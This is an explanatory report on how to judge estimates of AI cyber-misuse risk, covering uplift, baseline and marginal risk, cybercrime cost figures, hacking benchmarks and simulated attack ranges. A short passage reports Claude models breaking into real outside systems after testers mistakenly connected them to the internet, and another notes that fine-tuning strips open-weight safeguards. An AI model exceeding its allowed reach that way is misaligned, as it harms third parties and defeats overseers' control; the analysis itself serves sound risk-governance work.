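# Judging Whether Estimates of AI Misuse Risk Are Reliable Enough to Act On

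## What a misuse risk estimate is and what decisions rest on it

An AI misuse risk estimate is a judgement of how much harm malicious people will do with an AI system. It can be a number, such as an expected loss in dollars per year, or a grade such as "high". AI companies make these estimates before they release a model, and governments and outside researchers make them too. Laws in California and the European Union now require the largest developers to assess at least the most severe risks.

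Suppose a company has trained a model that is very good at hacking. It finds unknown flaws in software and writes programs that exploit them. The company must decide whether to release the model, to whom, and with what safeguards (measures that make misuse harder, such as refusals, filters, account monitoring and restricted access). Holding the model back also has a downside, because people who defend computer systems could use the same skill to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes one such decision, in which the company delayed parts of the development and release of its Astra model, strengthened its protections, and limited access to the most advanced hacking abilities.

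A company in this position wants to know how much more crime there will be if it goes ahead, but when it decides, it has mostly test scores.

### Capability, uplift and risk

People who argue about misuse often conflate three claims: that a model can do a hacking task (capability), that people hack better with the model than without it (uplift), and that more harm results (risk). Evidence for one is at best partial evidence for the next.

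A capability claim describes what a model can do under stated test conditions. It doesn't cover who might misuse the model or who might be harmed. The usual evidence is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which testers score AI models. Many cybersecurity benchmarks consist of "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a deliberately weakened system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. An example of a capability claim is "The model solves 80% of these exercises with these tools and this much time."

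Uplift is the change in what a person can do, or in the harm that results, because they have access to an AI system. It is relative to a stated counterfactual, meaning what the same person would have had without that system, such as a search engine or another AI model. Most experiments can observe only the change in what people can do. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring this change as the ratio of performance with the model to performance without it. If 10 people in 100 complete a task with ordinary tools and 30 in 100 complete it with the model, the ratio is 3. If nobody completes it with ordinary tools and somebody does with the model, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that the model has given people an ability they did not have. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*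 (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word suggests improvement, while people with AI can also do no better, or worse.

Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm in the world. There would be plenty of cybercrime without the new model, and that level of harm is the baseline risk. The marginal risk is the harm the model adds. A company deciding whether to release the model mainly needs to estimate the marginal risk, because the baseline exists whatever the company decides.

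A high test score means uplift only if several things are true. The test conditions have to resemble the attacker's. Testers often measure a model before its developer has applied safeguards, and they give it hacking tools and an explicit goal. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry association Frontier Model Forum, points out that an actual attacker works under more ambiguous conditions. The attacker may also face defenders who are missing from the simulated network. The user also has to know what to ask for and notice when the answer is wrong. Most importantly, the task has to be one that was holding the user back. A model that writes flawless phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) is little help to a gang that already writes good ones.

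A low capability score does not rule out uplift either, because a model that cannot finish a task alone may still help a person finish it if the person can do the step the model gets wrong. When a model can run an entire attack by itself, the user contributes little more than a target, so for a novice, the model's capability and the uplift it provides are nearly the same. This is why the cyber provisions of company frameworks, according to the Frontier Model Forum, typically focus on two dangers: a model that significantly helps people with little expertise, and a model that completes attacks without human intervention.

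To estimate risk from uplift, an analyst must make assumptions about people who never took part in any experiment. The analyst has to assume that results from volunteers on safe practice tasks also apply to threat actors, the people or groups who might carry out an attack, when they attempt real break-ins. Someone with a motive also has to use the model for more than replacing a tool that worked just as well, and the rest of the crime has to succeed. A ransomware gang, which locks a victim's files and demands payment, gains little by breaking into twice as many companies if it has no staff to negotiate with them. The risk also depends on defenders, who may have the same model. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) therefore argues that an assessment has to cover attackers' operations and the impact of attacks as well as technical capability.

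### The four factors of expected harm

A simple formula shows where these assumptions enter:

expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success per attempt × harm per success

The formula comes from ordinary risk management, where analysts multiply how often an event starts, how likely it is to lead to harm, and how much harm it does. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to AI and splits the frequency of attacks into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes. It separates the two because AI can draw in people who would not otherwise have tried and can also let existing criminals work faster.

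AI can also change the other two factors. Better reconnaissance or better malicious code raises the chance of success, and harm per success rises when attackers can reach richer or better-defended victims. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses the four factors in all nine of its cyber risk models. It calls a higher chance of success "efficacy uplift," more attacks "volume uplift," and the ability to reach larger, more valuable and better-defended victims "target uplift."

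A hypothetical example shows how the factors combine by comparing one type of attack in a year without the new model and a year with it.

| Factor | Without the model | With the model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 200 | 250 | × 1.25 |
| Attempts per attacker | 10 | 20 | × 2 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 3% | × 1.5 |
| Harm per success | $500,000 | $600,000 | × 1.2 |
| Expected yearly harm | $20 million | $90 million | × 4.5 |

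The baseline risk is $20 million and the marginal risk is $70 million. The total is therefore $90 million, 4.5 times the baseline, even though no single factor more than doubles. A human uplift trial, which assigns people to work with or without AI and compares their results, might detect the change in the chance of success and perhaps some of the gain in speed. It could not measure how many new attackers there would be. An analyst who assumed that total risk grew by the trial's factor of 1.5 would expect $30 million of harm, a third of the correct total.

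Multiplying the factors is a simplification because it treats them as independent, when in fact they affect one another. More people attempt attacks when attacks become more profitable, and growing losses lead potential victims to spend more on defence. An analyst who ignores these reactions can overestimate or underestimate the risk.

An "expected" loss is an average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability, so very different risks can have the same expected loss. Forty thefts of $500,000 each year and a 1-in-500 yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster both have an expected loss of $20 million a year. A company or a government may care far more about the disaster, so it needs to know the chance of extreme losses as well as the mean. The two can change by different amounts. When the experts surveyed for *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* were asked to assume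 that a particular AI capability was widely available, their median probability of an attack costing $10 billion or more in 2026 roughly tripled, while their median expected yearly damages rose two- to fivefold.

### Decisions that rest on the estimate

The company with the hacking model can release it, delay it or withhold it. Delay makes sense when the estimated risk is too high for now but the company expects to reduce it. For example, Anthropic postponed a model by six weeks, saying that its misuse classifiers (programs that detect harmful use) were not yet good enough, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

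A developer can restrict access to a model instead of withholding it or releasing it to everyone. Google restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026), and OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of approved customers first (Shao, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, 2026). Restriction mainly limits the number of attackers, so an estimate for a restricted release depends on how well the company vets its customers and how easily outsiders can steal or borrow an account. By contrast, anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and its developer can neither monitor its use nor withdraw it, so the developer cannot correct for an estimate that was too low.

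Choosing how strong safeguards should be requires comparing the expected harm with and without them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to assess "residual risk", the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, by the scale and probability of harm, and not to deploy a model while that risk exceeds acceptable levels. Murray and colleagues criticize the usual industry approach, in which companies test what a model can do and add safeguards when it can do too much. Because the companies never measure the risk itself, they cannot know how much the safeguards lower it.

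Many of these decisions depend on capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which a company or a rule requires set safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development as well. Companies could instead set risk thresholds, which are limits on the likelihood or severity of harm. The Frontier Model Forum says capability thresholds are more common in cybersecurity because they are easier to measure. This advantage is partly illusory, because every capability threshold depends on a risk estimate, usually unwritten, of roughly the level of ability at which harm becomes unacceptable.

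The wording of thresholds widens the gap. Several companies set theirs at "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faults Amazon's framework for relying on "material uplift" without giving a figure, and the Forum concedes that "significant" is ambiguous and leaves each developer to use its own judgement. Two companies could get the same result from the same trial and disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

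Developers also use misuse risk estimates to meet legal duties. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires developers of the most advanced models with yearly revenues above $500 million to publish how they define and assess capability thresholds, how they apply mitigations, and how they review both when deciding to deploy. The catastrophic risks it covers involve a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. An average yearly figure does not show how likely such an incident is. The law also includes a counterfactual comparison, because it excludes information that people can already find in much the same form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model.

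Providers that follow the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, according to the Georgetown research centre CSET. These estimates may be numbers, rough bands or descriptions in words, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. A legally adequate estimate can therefore be much vaguer than the table above.

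### Four tests of reliability

**Validity** is whether the estimate measures the right thing, which depends on the question. If the company wants to know about marginal risk and has only a benchmark score, the score may be accurate without measuring marginal risk. The same score could be valid for judging whether this model is better than last year's at finding flaws in software. Validity can also fail in less obvious ways. For example, if the solutions to published exercises were in the model's training data, a high score reflects memory more than skill.

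**Precision** is how narrow the range around an estimate is. "Between $80 million and $120 million a year" is much more precise than "between $5 million and $400 million a year." Ranges widen quickly when factors multiply. If each of the four factors could be twice its best guess, the true product could be sixteen times the estimate, although errors in different directions will partly cancel. A narrow range is not necessarily a good sign, because an analyst can get one by leaving things out. Verbal grades also have ranges, but readers cannot see how wide they are.

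**Calibration** is how closely past estimates from the same people or methods have matched what happened. When well-calibrated forecasters give many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen, and their 90% ranges contain the true value about nine times in ten. Judging calibration therefore takes a record of many estimates and their outcomes. For AI misuse that record is thin because, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge in setting out their method, there is little data on realised harm that anyone can tie directly to AI. Acting on estimates limits the record further, because if a company withholds a model that it expects to do great harm, nobody finds out how much harm the model would have done. Numerical forecasts are at least easier to check later. If losses stay flat, a forecast that they would grow tenfold looks bad, whereas "significant" growth is vague enough to fit almost any outcome.

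**Decision relevance** is whether a plausible error would change the decision. Suppose the company will hold the model back if expected yearly harm exceeds $100 million. An estimate of $1 million to $50 million settles the decision, provided the range reflects the real uncertainty, while a proportionally much narrower estimate of $80 million to $120 million does not. Some rules specify which way to decide in doubtful cases. For example, OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had.

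Whether an estimate is reliable enough also depends on the decision. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures from their cyber models for now, but they expect such models to help defenders see which parts of an attack deserve attention first. An estimate that could be wrong by a factor of ten may be good enough for choosing which accounts to monitor, because a mistake wastes some effort and the company can correct it within days. The same error could change a decision about whether to publish a model's weights, which is permanent.

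## Stating exactly what is being estimated

The claim "this model doubles the risk of cybercrime" could mean dozens of things. The company with the hacking model can't check it or act on it without knowing who the attackers are, how experienced they are with AI, what they are attacking, what they would use instead of the model, and whether the model's safeguards are on. Two analysts who answer these questions differently can use the same evidence and reach correct estimates that differ by a factor of ten.

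A claim the company could use would be more like this: "If we offer the model to the public with its current safeguards, ransomware gangs without their own programmers will break into 20% to 60% more small businesses in 2027 than they would with the tools and AI models they already have." The wording is clumsy, but changing almost any phrase would change the number.

### The attacker, the attack and the conditions of use

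A model that explains how to break into a badly configured server may greatly increase what a teenager can do but add nothing to what an intelligence agency can do. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four levels of attacker for open-weight models: ordinary users, who rely on published tools and tricks; skilled developers, who can retrain a model on one machine; professional teams, who can rework it thoroughly; and organisations with resources comparable to an AI developer's. Once a professional team has stripped out a model's safeguards and republished it, ordinary users only have to download the result, so an analyst can't assume that unskilled criminals will face the safeguards just because they couldn't remove them. However, the largest open-weight models take a lot of computing power to run and retrain, and Tse and colleagues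 think this concentrates the risk among well-resourced attackers.

The type of attack matters as much as the attacker, because "cybercrime" covers everything from romance scams to sabotage of power grids, and researchers can test only a few routes to any of these. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who run human uplift trials. One warned that finding no uplift on one route does not rule out uplift on routes nobody studied.

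Whether a risk estimate should count safeguards depends on who controls the model. If a company runs the model on its own computers, the relevant risk is what remains with refusals, filters and monitoring in place, allowing for attackers who get around them. For an open-weight model, Tse and colleagues recommend judging the worst that a well-resourced attacker could get out of it through further training. A small number of harmful training examples can undo a model's training to refuse, and after release the developer can't rely on filters or account bans.

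People also get better at using AI. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected a complete novice to gain little from a model, but thought the novice might succeed at the same task after six months of learning. Another complained that people confuse how well users do with AI now and how well they would do after a few more years of practice. A company that can withdraw its model at any time mostly needs to know about today's users. An open-weight model stays available for good, so the people using it two years from now, and the tools they have built around it, matter more.

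A small average improvement can conceal a large improvement for a few people. If a model turned five failures into successes in a trial with 100 people and made no difference to the other 95, the average success rate would rise by only five percentage points. Those five successes could still matter, because a gang needs just one member who can write working malicious code. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore contrast the worst-case uplift for determined bad actors, which matters for misuse, with the average improvement for typical users. However, "worst case" can mean the most capable users, a model without safeguards, or the pessimistic end of the analyst's uncertainty. An estimate that combines all three is far more extreme than one that uses any of them alone.

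### Compared with what

The choice of counterfactual can change the answer more than any of these. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, built their framework for assessing open-weight models around it. Some researchers had warned that such models could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, and others had replied that the same information was already on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues proposed to clarify disputes like this by estimating marginal risk in six steps, which they tried out on the automated search for flaws in software:

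1. **Identify the threat.** The attackers would be individual hackers, small groups and states.
2. **Describe the existing risk without open-weight models.** Attackers had long used automatic tools to find flaws.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Defenders could run the same tools, protect systems in several layers, and pay outsiders to report flaws.
4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** The researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating the search with open-weight models.
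5. **Ask how easily defenders could respond.** They could use the same models to find and fix flaws.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them.

They concluded that the marginal risk was low. The same steps led to the opposite conclusion for fake sexual images of real people, because open-weight models had made such images much easier for non-experts to produce and good defences were hard to find. They also checked seven earlier misuse studies against the framework and judged the risk analysis incomplete in six.

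The verdict on hacking applied to the models of early 2024 and can't simply be assumed to hold for today's. In April 2026, two closed models showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had seen since it began testing. The six steps are still a good checklist, and an analyst who had written down the assumptions in step six would know what to re-examine.

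An analyst can use the framework with several baselines, including web search, existing software, and a closed model that people reach through its developer's servers. Comparing an open-weight release with a closed model takes some care, because the closed model isn't automatically safe. Its developer often can't tell whether a request to look for software flaws comes from a criminal or from the software's owner.

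In their proposal from MIT for measuring harmful capability uplift, Vaccaro and colleagues use conventional tools (public documents, search engines and ordinary software) as the counterfactual. They recommend measuring how well people do with those tools, how well the AI does alone, and how well people do with the AI. The AI-alone result shows whether people contributed anything or just passed on the model's answer. Keeping the comparison group away from AI is a separate difficulty.

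With this counterfactual, the uplift ratio includes everything that AI adds, including what older models already added. Vaccaro and colleagues list published results for one biology task on which people scored 1.32 times as high with Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 as without AI, 1.82 times as high with Opus 4, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5. If the comparison group was the same throughout, people with Opus 4.5 did almost twice as well as people without AI but only 8% better than people with Opus 4. The list gives no sample sizes for this task, and a difference of 8% could easily be chance. The near doubling is the figure to use for how much AI has changed what people can do, while the 8% is closer to what the release of Opus 4.5 added for somebody who could already use Opus 4.

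### A baseline that keeps rising

Existing models seem the natural comparison for a release decision, because withholding a new model can't take away abilities that criminals already have. But if every developer makes this comparison for every release, the total increase in harm can be large. If ten models in a row each raise harm by 10% over the one before, no single release looks alarming, yet harm after the tenth is 2.6 times what it was at the start. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that small increases can compound this way even when each release looks acceptable. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called the gradual shift in reference points a "boiling frog" problem.

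Comparing a new model only with existing ones can leave out how close they all are to human experts. Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested it on practical biology knowledge relevant to misuse. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that it scored 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's leading closed models, and that other developers' open-weight models did about as well. By that comparison it added almost nothing, but the best models on the test came within five points of OpenAI's estimate of how human experts would score.

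In late 2026, the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by roughly three to seven months, depending on the measure. In May, the research group Epoch AI reported that the lag in general ability had averaged four months since January. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December. The lag in hacking seems to be longer. In October, Barry estimated it at six to seven months for Epoch AI, using Z.ai's GLM-5.3 (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). In July, AISI had put the previous version, GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models.

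The lag before an equivalent open-weight model appears affects how much harm a closed release adds. The hypothetical model in the previous section's table adds $70 million of harm a year. If an equally capable open-weight model will appear in six months whatever the company does, releasing now adds only about $35 million, because the later harm would have happened anyway. This assumes that the company's actions don't affect when the open-weight model appears, which is a large assumption. The open-weight developer can't make the same argument, because its own release ends the lag, although it may be able to point to a rival with a similar model nearly ready. If three developers are each about to publish equivalent models, each can truthfully say that its own release makes no difference, even though together they cause all of the added harm. Company rules that refer to rivals' releases raise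 the same difficulty.

A sensible precaution is to compare the risk both with what attackers can get today, which bears on the release, and with a fixed point in the past, which shows how the total risk is changing. Murray and colleagues use a fixed baseline. They estimate the risk without language models, relying heavily on historical rates of attack, and then work out how much the models add. New releases can't raise that baseline, but it becomes more hypothetical every year.

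Tse and colleagues would instead tie precautions to a model's distance from the closed frontier, with only light checks for models well below it. This is a weak rule when the frontier moves so quickly, because a model six months behind in December can do things that no public model could do in the spring. They also tell developers to review periodically whether cumulative trends have changed the appropriate threshold for release, and their approach would have to rely mostly on that review.

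### Relative and absolute uplift

Even with the counterfactual fixed, a ratio leaves out how much harm there was to multiply. In these examples each attacker makes one attempt:

| What changes | Successful attacks without the model | With the model | Ratio | Attacks added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 attackers' chance of success rises from 0.1% to 0.2% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 100 attackers' chance of success rises from 20% to 40% | 20 | 40 | 2 | 20 |
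| The number of attackers rises from 100 to 300, each with a 20% chance | 20 | 60 | 3 | 40 |

If 100 people each attempt an attack, doubling a 20% chance of success adds 20 successful attacks on average, 200 times as many as doubling a 0.1% chance. Going from no chance to a 0.1% chance is an infinite increase as a ratio, but it also adds only 0.1 attacks. Vaccaro and colleagues nonetheless want the highest level of scrutiny for any model that gives people an ability they lacked. For the gravest crimes they have a point, because a count of attacks ignores severity. An extra 0.1 attacks costing $10 billion each add $1 billion of expected harm, while 20 extra thefts of $500,000 each add $10 million.

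If AI triples the number of attackers from 100 to 300 without making anyone a better hacker, the number of attacks triples, but a human uplift trial would find no effect. Data on success rates could even make the risk appear to fall. If the 200 newcomers are less skilled and succeed only 5% of the time, the average success rate falls from 20% to 10%, yet the number of successful attacks rises from 20 to 30.

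### How much cybercrime there already is

Turning a percentage into dollars requires a figure for existing harm, and nobody has a good one for cybercrime as a whole. Estimates range from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars a year. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, reviews 27 estimates, 20 of which were calculated for the study from other organisations' data.

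The losses that victims report to the FBI, $16.6 billion in 2024, are near the bottom of the range. Most of these victims are American, and most victims never report. If losses elsewhere are proportional to the size of the economy, the world total is about $630 billion if only one in ten victims reports, and about $70 billion if nine in ten do.

Three models that the RAND Corporation published in 2018 are near the top, with totals of $799 billion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion. Lukosiute and colleagues have very low confidence in all three as measures of actual losses. The two lower totals leave out the probability of an attack and add up what companies could lose if attackers hit everything exposed. The $10.1 trillion total even includes assets like cornfields. The highest total extrapolates from about 900 unusually costly incidents to whole industries, and would amount to about 22%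 of the world's economic output. Press headlines can give similarly high figures. *Cybercrime To Cost The World $12.2 Trillion Annually By 2031* (Braue, 2025) repeats a prediction of $10.5 trillion for 2025 from the research firm Cybersecurity Ventures. Lukosiute and colleagues point out that companies that sell security have a commercial reason to like large numbers.

Their own estimate covers money stolen or extorted, the cost of responding to attacks, and spending on prevention. It omits losses that are harder to price, such as stolen trade secrets, damaged reputations and harm to national security. They built it from three parts:

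- **Businesses, about $200 billion a year.** In a British government survey of 2,180 businesses, 43% had experienced a breach or attack in the past year, 16% of those had suffered a bad outcome, and the worst incident had cost them £8,260 on average. That works out at about $726 per business surveyed. The researchers tripled this to allow for other incidents, multiplied it by the number of British businesses with employees, and scaled it up to include the public sector and then the world.
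- **Individuals, about $200 billion.** A 2020 survey of some 10,000 American adults implies a yearly loss of $49 per person from six kinds of crime. The researchers adjusted this for inflation and for the crimes that the survey left out, then scaled it up to the world.
- **Prevention, about $100 billion.** Organisations spend about $200 billion a year on security, and the researchers assumed that half of this pays for responding to attacks, which the business figure already includes.

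The total is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Changing a single assumption can change it a lot. The tripling is a guess between one, if the worst incident accounts for the whole cost, and about 20, if every attack in the year is equally bad. The business figure alone would be roughly $60 billion at the low extreme and $1.2 trillion at the high one. The calculation for individuals assumes that the six crimes make up 30% of the total, but the study also gives their share in 2024 as 14%, which would raise the figure for individuals to about $440 billion. The estimate is still much better than the headlines because a reader can see and change each assumption.

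This uncertainty is a serious problem for any threshold that a company sets as a percentage increase in harm. On the central estimate, 20% more cybercrime means an extra $100 billion a year, but across the 90% range it could mean anything from $20 billion to $200 billion. A threshold in dollars has the reverse problem, since an extra $100 billion is a 10% rise if cybercrime now costs $1 trillion and a doubling if it costs $100 billion. The company also couldn't check afterwards whether harm had crossed the threshold, because the totals are too uncertain to reveal the effect of AI. Lukosiute and colleagues suggest tracking representative types of crime separately and having a standing panel of specialists judge whether AI has raised the damage from each by, say, 20%.

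A threshold must also specify whether it applies to a single event or to a year's total. Company frameworks typically concern single catastrophes. A high estimate of the damage from the 2017 WannaCry ransomware outbreak, one of the costliest cyberattacks ever, is $10 billion. Millions of small frauds could add $100 billion in losses in a year, with each one too small for such a framework to cover.

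### Counting the harm that defenders prevent

Net risk is the change in total harm once defenders use the model too. They have some advantages over attackers. Kapoor and colleagues argue that defenders benefit more from fast automated analysis because they have better access to their own systems, and anyone can run an open-weight model on private servers to look for flaws. But fixes take time to reach users. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page listed a study in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

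The benefits are also uneven. Large companies and rich countries do most of the spending on security, so Lukosiute and colleagues expect that small businesses, hospitals and poorer countries may gain less from AI defences, even though their attackers can use AI too. Total harm could therefore fall while harm to the people least able to protect themselves rises, so an estimate of net risk should show who gains and who loses.

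Net risk is the right quantity for deciding whether to release a model, because holding it back keeps it from defenders as well as attackers. The estimate also depends on which alternative the release is compared with. For example, a type of crime might cost $100 million a year without the model. If a public release let attackers do $40 million more damage and let defenders prevent $30 million, the total would rise to $110 million. If the company instead gave the model only to vetted defenders, they might prevent $25 million, and the total would fall to $75 million. A public release would therefore add $10 million a year compared with no release, and $35 million compared with the restricted one. Neither comparison includes benefits outside security, such as scientific research, which is partly why Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework cannot settle a release decision by itself.

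Attacker uplift is the better quantity to estimate for designing safeguards and choosing which accounts to monitor. If two filters leave defenders equally free to work, the company only needs to know which one reduces attacker uplift more. If a filter also blocks legitimate security work, the company has to weigh the defenders' losses against the attackers'.

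## Judging evidence from tests of the model alone

The company with the hacking model can find out what the model does by itself long before finding out what criminals would do with it. Testers give the model a goal, some software tools and a target, and a program usually checks whether the model reached the goal. The test needs no volunteers, so the company can repeat it on every new version.

### Puzzles, real flaws and simulated networks

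The simplest targets are capture-the-flag exercises. Cybench, a public benchmark, has 40 of them from four hacking competitions, and the hardest took teams of human experts nearly 25 hours, according to AI World. A model solves an exercise by producing a hidden piece of text, so scoring takes no judgement. A first-attempt score of 80% means a single try succeeds four times in five, averaged across the exercises.

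*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tests models on flaws that people had found in real software. It covers 40 flaws across 25 systems, and each flaw had earned a reward of between $10 and $30,485. Every flaw comes with three tasks. In Detect, the model has to find a flaw in the software without hints. In Exploit, it receives a full report of the flaw and has to write a working attack. In Patch, it has to repair the flaw without breaking anything else. An Exploit attack counts only if it works on the faulty version and fails on the repaired one, which rules out attacks that don't rely on the flaw.

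The best systems in 2025 scored 12.5% on BountyBench's Detect tasks, 67.5% on Exploit and 90% on Patch, with up to three attempts per task. A headline that AI "can hack real software" could therefore refer to 5 flaws out of 40 or to 27, depending on how much the testers had told the model. The scores are also imprecise. If the 40 flaws are a random sample of similar ones, 27 successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 52% to 80%. BountyBench also attaches dollar values to successes, but these are rewards for reporting or fixing flaws and, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, don't account for the harm an attack could do.

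Tests on simulated networks, known as cyber ranges, come closer to an actual break-in. *How good is Mythos?* quotes AISI's point that even expert-level capture-the-flag exercises test skills in isolation, while a real attack chains dozens of steps across many machines. One of AISI's ranges, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps.

By late 2026, several of these tests have little room left to measure improvement. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved every Cybench exercise it was given on the first attempt, according to *Section 3*, a summary of the cybersecurity chapter in Anthropic's own report on the model. An earlier model, Opus 4.5, had scored 89%. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete The Last Ones. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a month later a newer version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and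 finished AISI's other range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (Axios, 2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that tests meant to last for years "are saturated in months".

A perfect score shows only the minimum a model can do, so two models with perfect scores can still differ a lot. Some sceptics who said Anthropic was exaggerating pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined the public evidence and found that Mythos Preview was further ahead, mainly because of harder tests where scores could still differ.

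### Whether a score can settle the question of risk

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk* argues that a benchmark leaves out much of what a risk assessment needs, including whether criminals adopt a technique and how much harm they do with it. Lukošiūtė and Swanda expect criminals to adopt AI when it cuts their costs, lets them reach more victims, requires less skill or gets past defences.

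Phishing is Lukošiūtė and Swanda's best example. Language models could write fluent scam emails by the end of 2022, yet the FBI saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023. An industry group recorded a sudden drop that year and attributed it to the closure of a service that gave away free web addresses. They infer that writing the emails probably wasn't what held phishers back, though they acknowledge that criminals may just have been slow to adopt the new tools. Fluency may even have been the wrong thing to measure, because according to one argument they cite, scammers make their emails implausible on purpose so that only the most gullible people reply.

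Lukošiūtė and Swanda also tested three leading models of the time on 100 realistic requests for hacking help. The models answered at least 90% of the requests, and between 33% and 55% of their answers were correct. The researchers judged the risk to be only moderate, because this help sped up known techniques and wouldn't let a complete novice carry out an attack. They may well have been right, but they had no data on novices or on criminals' costs, so their verdict rests on judgement, whereas the benchmark at least provided a measurement.

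Their argument is much stronger against high scores than against low ones. If a model can't do an essential step of an attack even with good tools and many attempts, it can't do that step for a criminal either. Google DeepMind used a low score in this way in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025). Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 12 of 50 challenges and none of the 12 hardest, and the team concluded that it could neither carry out a whole attack nor significantly help with a high-impact one. The first conclusion follows fairly well. The second needs more support, because a model that fails alone can still help a person, and the testers allowed it only 30 commands per attempt. A high score can't settle the matter in the same way, because every other part of the crime still has to work.

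Both arguments date from early 2025, when models usually needed a person to join the steps of an attack. A model that completes a 32-step attack by itself needs little from its user, who can also run many copies at once. Success on a range therefore provides evidence about skill and scale that a Cybench score does not. Lukošiūtė and Swanda anticipated some of this when they wrote that the risk would rise considerably if freely available tools automated the work that follows a break-in.

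Some accidental evidence also suggests that these skills carry over to real targets. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which testers told Claude models they were in a simulation without internet access, but had mistakenly connected them to the internet. The models got into real systems belonging to other organisations. Four cases can't show how often this would work, or whether it would work against a well-defended bank.

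Low scores have also become less reassuring because they go out of date so quickly. A low score tells us little about the next model, even though it may still be good evidence about the one tested. One AISI range was still unsolved in April, but a newer version of the same model solved it about a month later. AISI also estimates how long a hacking task models can complete with 80% reliability. It first estimated that this length was doubling about every eight months, then revised the figure to 4.7 months. The newest models have "substantially exceeded" even that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

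### Which costly step AI makes cheap

The DeepMind team's main proposal was to ask which demanding parts of an attack a model makes easier. Rodriguez and colleagues started from more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and picked out common types of attack, such as phishing and malware. They divided each type into stages, from scouting the target to the final theft or damage. They then considered how much time, labour and expertise each stage takes, and how hard it is to repeat against many victims. The demanding stages are the bottlenecks, and the team built its 50 challenges around them. They compare the method to measuring inflation, where statisticians track the price of a fixed basket of goods.

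A simple calculation shows why bottlenecks matter so much. Suppose that an attack has six steps, that all of them have to work, and that each has the chance of success shown here:

| The six steps | Chance that the whole attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| All six at 70% | 12% |
| Five at 70%, one perfected | 17% |
| Five at 70%, one at 5% | 0.8% |
| Five at 70%, the weak one raised to 50% | 8.4% |
| Five perfected, the weak one still at 5% | 5% |

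When all the steps are equally hard, perfecting one of them helps only modestly. But if one step has a 5% chance of success, raising it to 50% makes the whole attack ten times as likely to succeed, which helps the attacker more than perfecting all five other steps. A model could therefore do very well on five of six benchmarks and still add less risk than a model that is only fairly good at the sixth task.

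The calculation assumes one try at each step. If an attacker can make three independent tries at the weak step without being noticed, the chance of success rises from 5% to 14%. With a hundred tries, it is over 99%. A cheap AI agent might therefore get through a bottleneck by retrying, without being any better at the step than a person. Retrying also helps to explain how models finish long ranges. With only one try at each step, a model would need an average success rate of about 98.4% per step to complete all 32 steps in 6 attempts out of 10.

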